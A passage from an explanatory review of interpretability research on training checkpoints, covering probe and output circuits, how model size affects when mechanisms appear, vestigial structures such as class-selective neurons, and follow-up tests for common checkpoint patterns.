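A probe's score and the model's next token can also depend on different parts of the network. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the circuit behind each in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They replaced the model's MLPs with *transcoders*, sparse networks that reproduce an MLP's output from separate features, and followed each feature's contribution either to the probe's score or to the next token's logit. The two circuits might differ in a harassment report, for example, where the model may follow a toxic quotation with a harmless word such as "removed" while still representing the quotation as toxic.

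They then removed features that appeared in only one of the two circuits, or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
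| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues describe this as a clean separation between representing a concept and producing a token. The toxicity result partly supports them, but the last row shows that the shared features matter at least as much to the probe as the separate ones. For truthfulness, the shared features matter far more. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's circuit left the truthfulness score unchanged.

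Some of the separation also comes from how the features were selected, because a feature found only in the probe's circuit is by definition one that the tracing did not link to the next token. It might still affect a later token. For example, a model that represents a quotation as toxic may use that information several words later.

The "emergence" in the title happens from layer to layer in trained models, not during training. Still, the result suggests another reason for a gap like the one Xun found. A rising probe score shows when the features that drive the probe form, and this may be well before, or after, the features that drive the answer form. Tracing both circuits at successive checkpoints would show whether the gap closes because the output begins to depend on the probe's features or because the model develops a separate pathway to the answer.

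### Do larger models learn earlier?

In some published studies, a mechanism appears after about the same number of training tokens at every model size. In others, it appears earlier in larger models, and in still others it appears later.

| Study | Sizes | Event | Reported effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | 70M–2.8B | Induction heads in task circuits | Little |
| Trott | 14M–410M | Attention to the previous token | Earlier in larger models |
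| Baherwani and colleagues | 14M–410M | Right next token on one prompt | Earlier in larger models |
| Xun | 1B–12B | Answer AUROC | Later in larger models |
| Wang and colleagues | 70M–1.4B | Change in how predictably weights move | Later in larger models |

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) supports both of the first two answers. Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. In every run, the strongest head developed this pattern at around step 1,000, and a single curve fitted to all sizes and seeds explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, though, this attention began to rise earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

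The differences between model sizes are small compared with the gaps between checkpoints at that point in training. They may also come partly from taking the strongest head in each model, since larger models have more heads to choose from. The highest of 400 random scores averages about three standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 25 only about two. Comparing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each model would remove this advantage.

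A mechanism can begin to form at the same point in training in models of different sizes, while a capability that depends on it appears earlier in larger models. Baherwani and colleagues' test requires the right token to be the model's first choice, and a model whose heads strengthen faster reaches that point sooner, even if the heads began forming at the same time. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) argues, using Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, that behaviour also goes through phases in a common order, which doesn't require the phases to occur at the same points in training.

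The evidence is weaker for the claim that larger models' answers become informative later, and Xun's published AUROC values do not support it. The 6.9B model is the first to reach an AUROC of 0.7, between steps 8,000 and 16,000. The 2.8B and 12B models follow between steps 16,000 and 32,000, and the 1B model, the smallest of the four, is last, between steps 64,000 and 143,000.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer delay in larger models. The change they tracked came at step 20,000 in the 70M model, step 48,000 in the 410M model and about step 100,000 in the 1.4B model. They measured how weights move rather than what the model can do, so this doesn't conflict with the earlier onset of capabilities. Their result also depends on the network's shape. The 1B and 1.4B models are equally wide, but only the deeper 1.4B model showed the change by the end of training.

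Differences in model size may explain much of the remaining disagreement. The studies that report earlier learning stop at 410 million parameters, while Xun's AUROC values start at 1 billion. Tigges and colleagues' behavioural results cover both ranges, and mid-sized models learned the indirect-object task fastest. Learning may therefore speed up with size and then slow down, at least on that task. But each of the larger models has only one run, so the slowdown could be due to chance. Testing every size on the same prompts with the same continuous score, using several seeds above 410 million parameters, would settle most of the dispute.

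### Leftovers from earlier in training

Timing can correct mistaken explanations of finished models even when it can't establish what produced a capability, as Naomi Saphra argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Researchers who look only at the final network tend to assume that any striking structure has a purpose. Saphra points out that the structure may have lost its original function, may be a side effect of training that never had one, or may have mattered only because something else needed it in order to develop.

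The main example in Quanta Magazine's 2025 interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* is about image networks with neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented them from developing these neurons, even though such a neuron looks essential for detecting cats.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity in early and intermediate layers rises in the first few epochs, falls quickly and then settles at a steady level. Ablating selective neurons does much more damage during the early rise than later, so the paper calls them a vestige of a phase in which they helped the network train successfully.

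The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The ablations show that the network relied on the selective neurons early in training, but not that it needed them to learn. If networks learn better when they can't form such neurons, as Saphra reports, this network might have learned better without them. Researchers could test this by suppressing selectivity only during the first few epochs and comparing the finished networks with normally trained ones.

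Checkpoints can settle some questions about the path of training without any intervention, as Saphra's own research shows. Her coauthors had found that text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might have been just an earlier stage on the way to the other. Checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, but those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued. The models in the worse cluster were therefore not all simply slow.

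She says explicitly that causal claims need interventions. In the interview, she also suggests comparing many runs that differ only in their seed, because a structure and a behaviour that vary together are probably linked. This is a better test than studying one run, though the structure and the behaviour could still both depend on some third feature of the starting weights. A harmless ablation is also not enough to show that a structure is vestigial, because another part may have taken over its role, or the test may have left out the inputs on which it matters.

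### Common patterns and the next test

The same curve often has several explanations that predict different results in a further experiment.

| Pattern across checkpoints | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is readable early but needed late | The input or the untrained network already carries it; later layers learn to use it; the early ablation missed a second copy | Probe step 0 and the input, then erase the variable at each checkpoint and refit the probe |
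| A variable is readable but steering does nothing | The direction is wrong; the push is too weak; the model ignores the variable | Choose a direction by its effect on the output and scale the push to each checkpoint |
| CKA is flat while behaviour jumps | A small direction carries the capability; a later layer starts using old information; the behavioural score is steep | Plot the loss on the right token, then copy single heads' outputs from the later checkpoint into the earlier one |
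| An ablation's effect fades while behaviour stays | Other heads replaced the ablated part; they duplicated it; later layers now compensate for its loss | Search again at the later checkpoint and ablate old and new parts together |

For the last pattern, the part's own activity helps narrow the explanations. A head that has lost its induction pattern, as several did in Xu's models, no longer does the same job, so compensation by later layers isn't enough to explain why ablating it has less effect. If a head has kept its pattern but ablating it does less damage, duplication or compensation is more likely, and ablating it together with its suspected duplicates would help distinguish the two.
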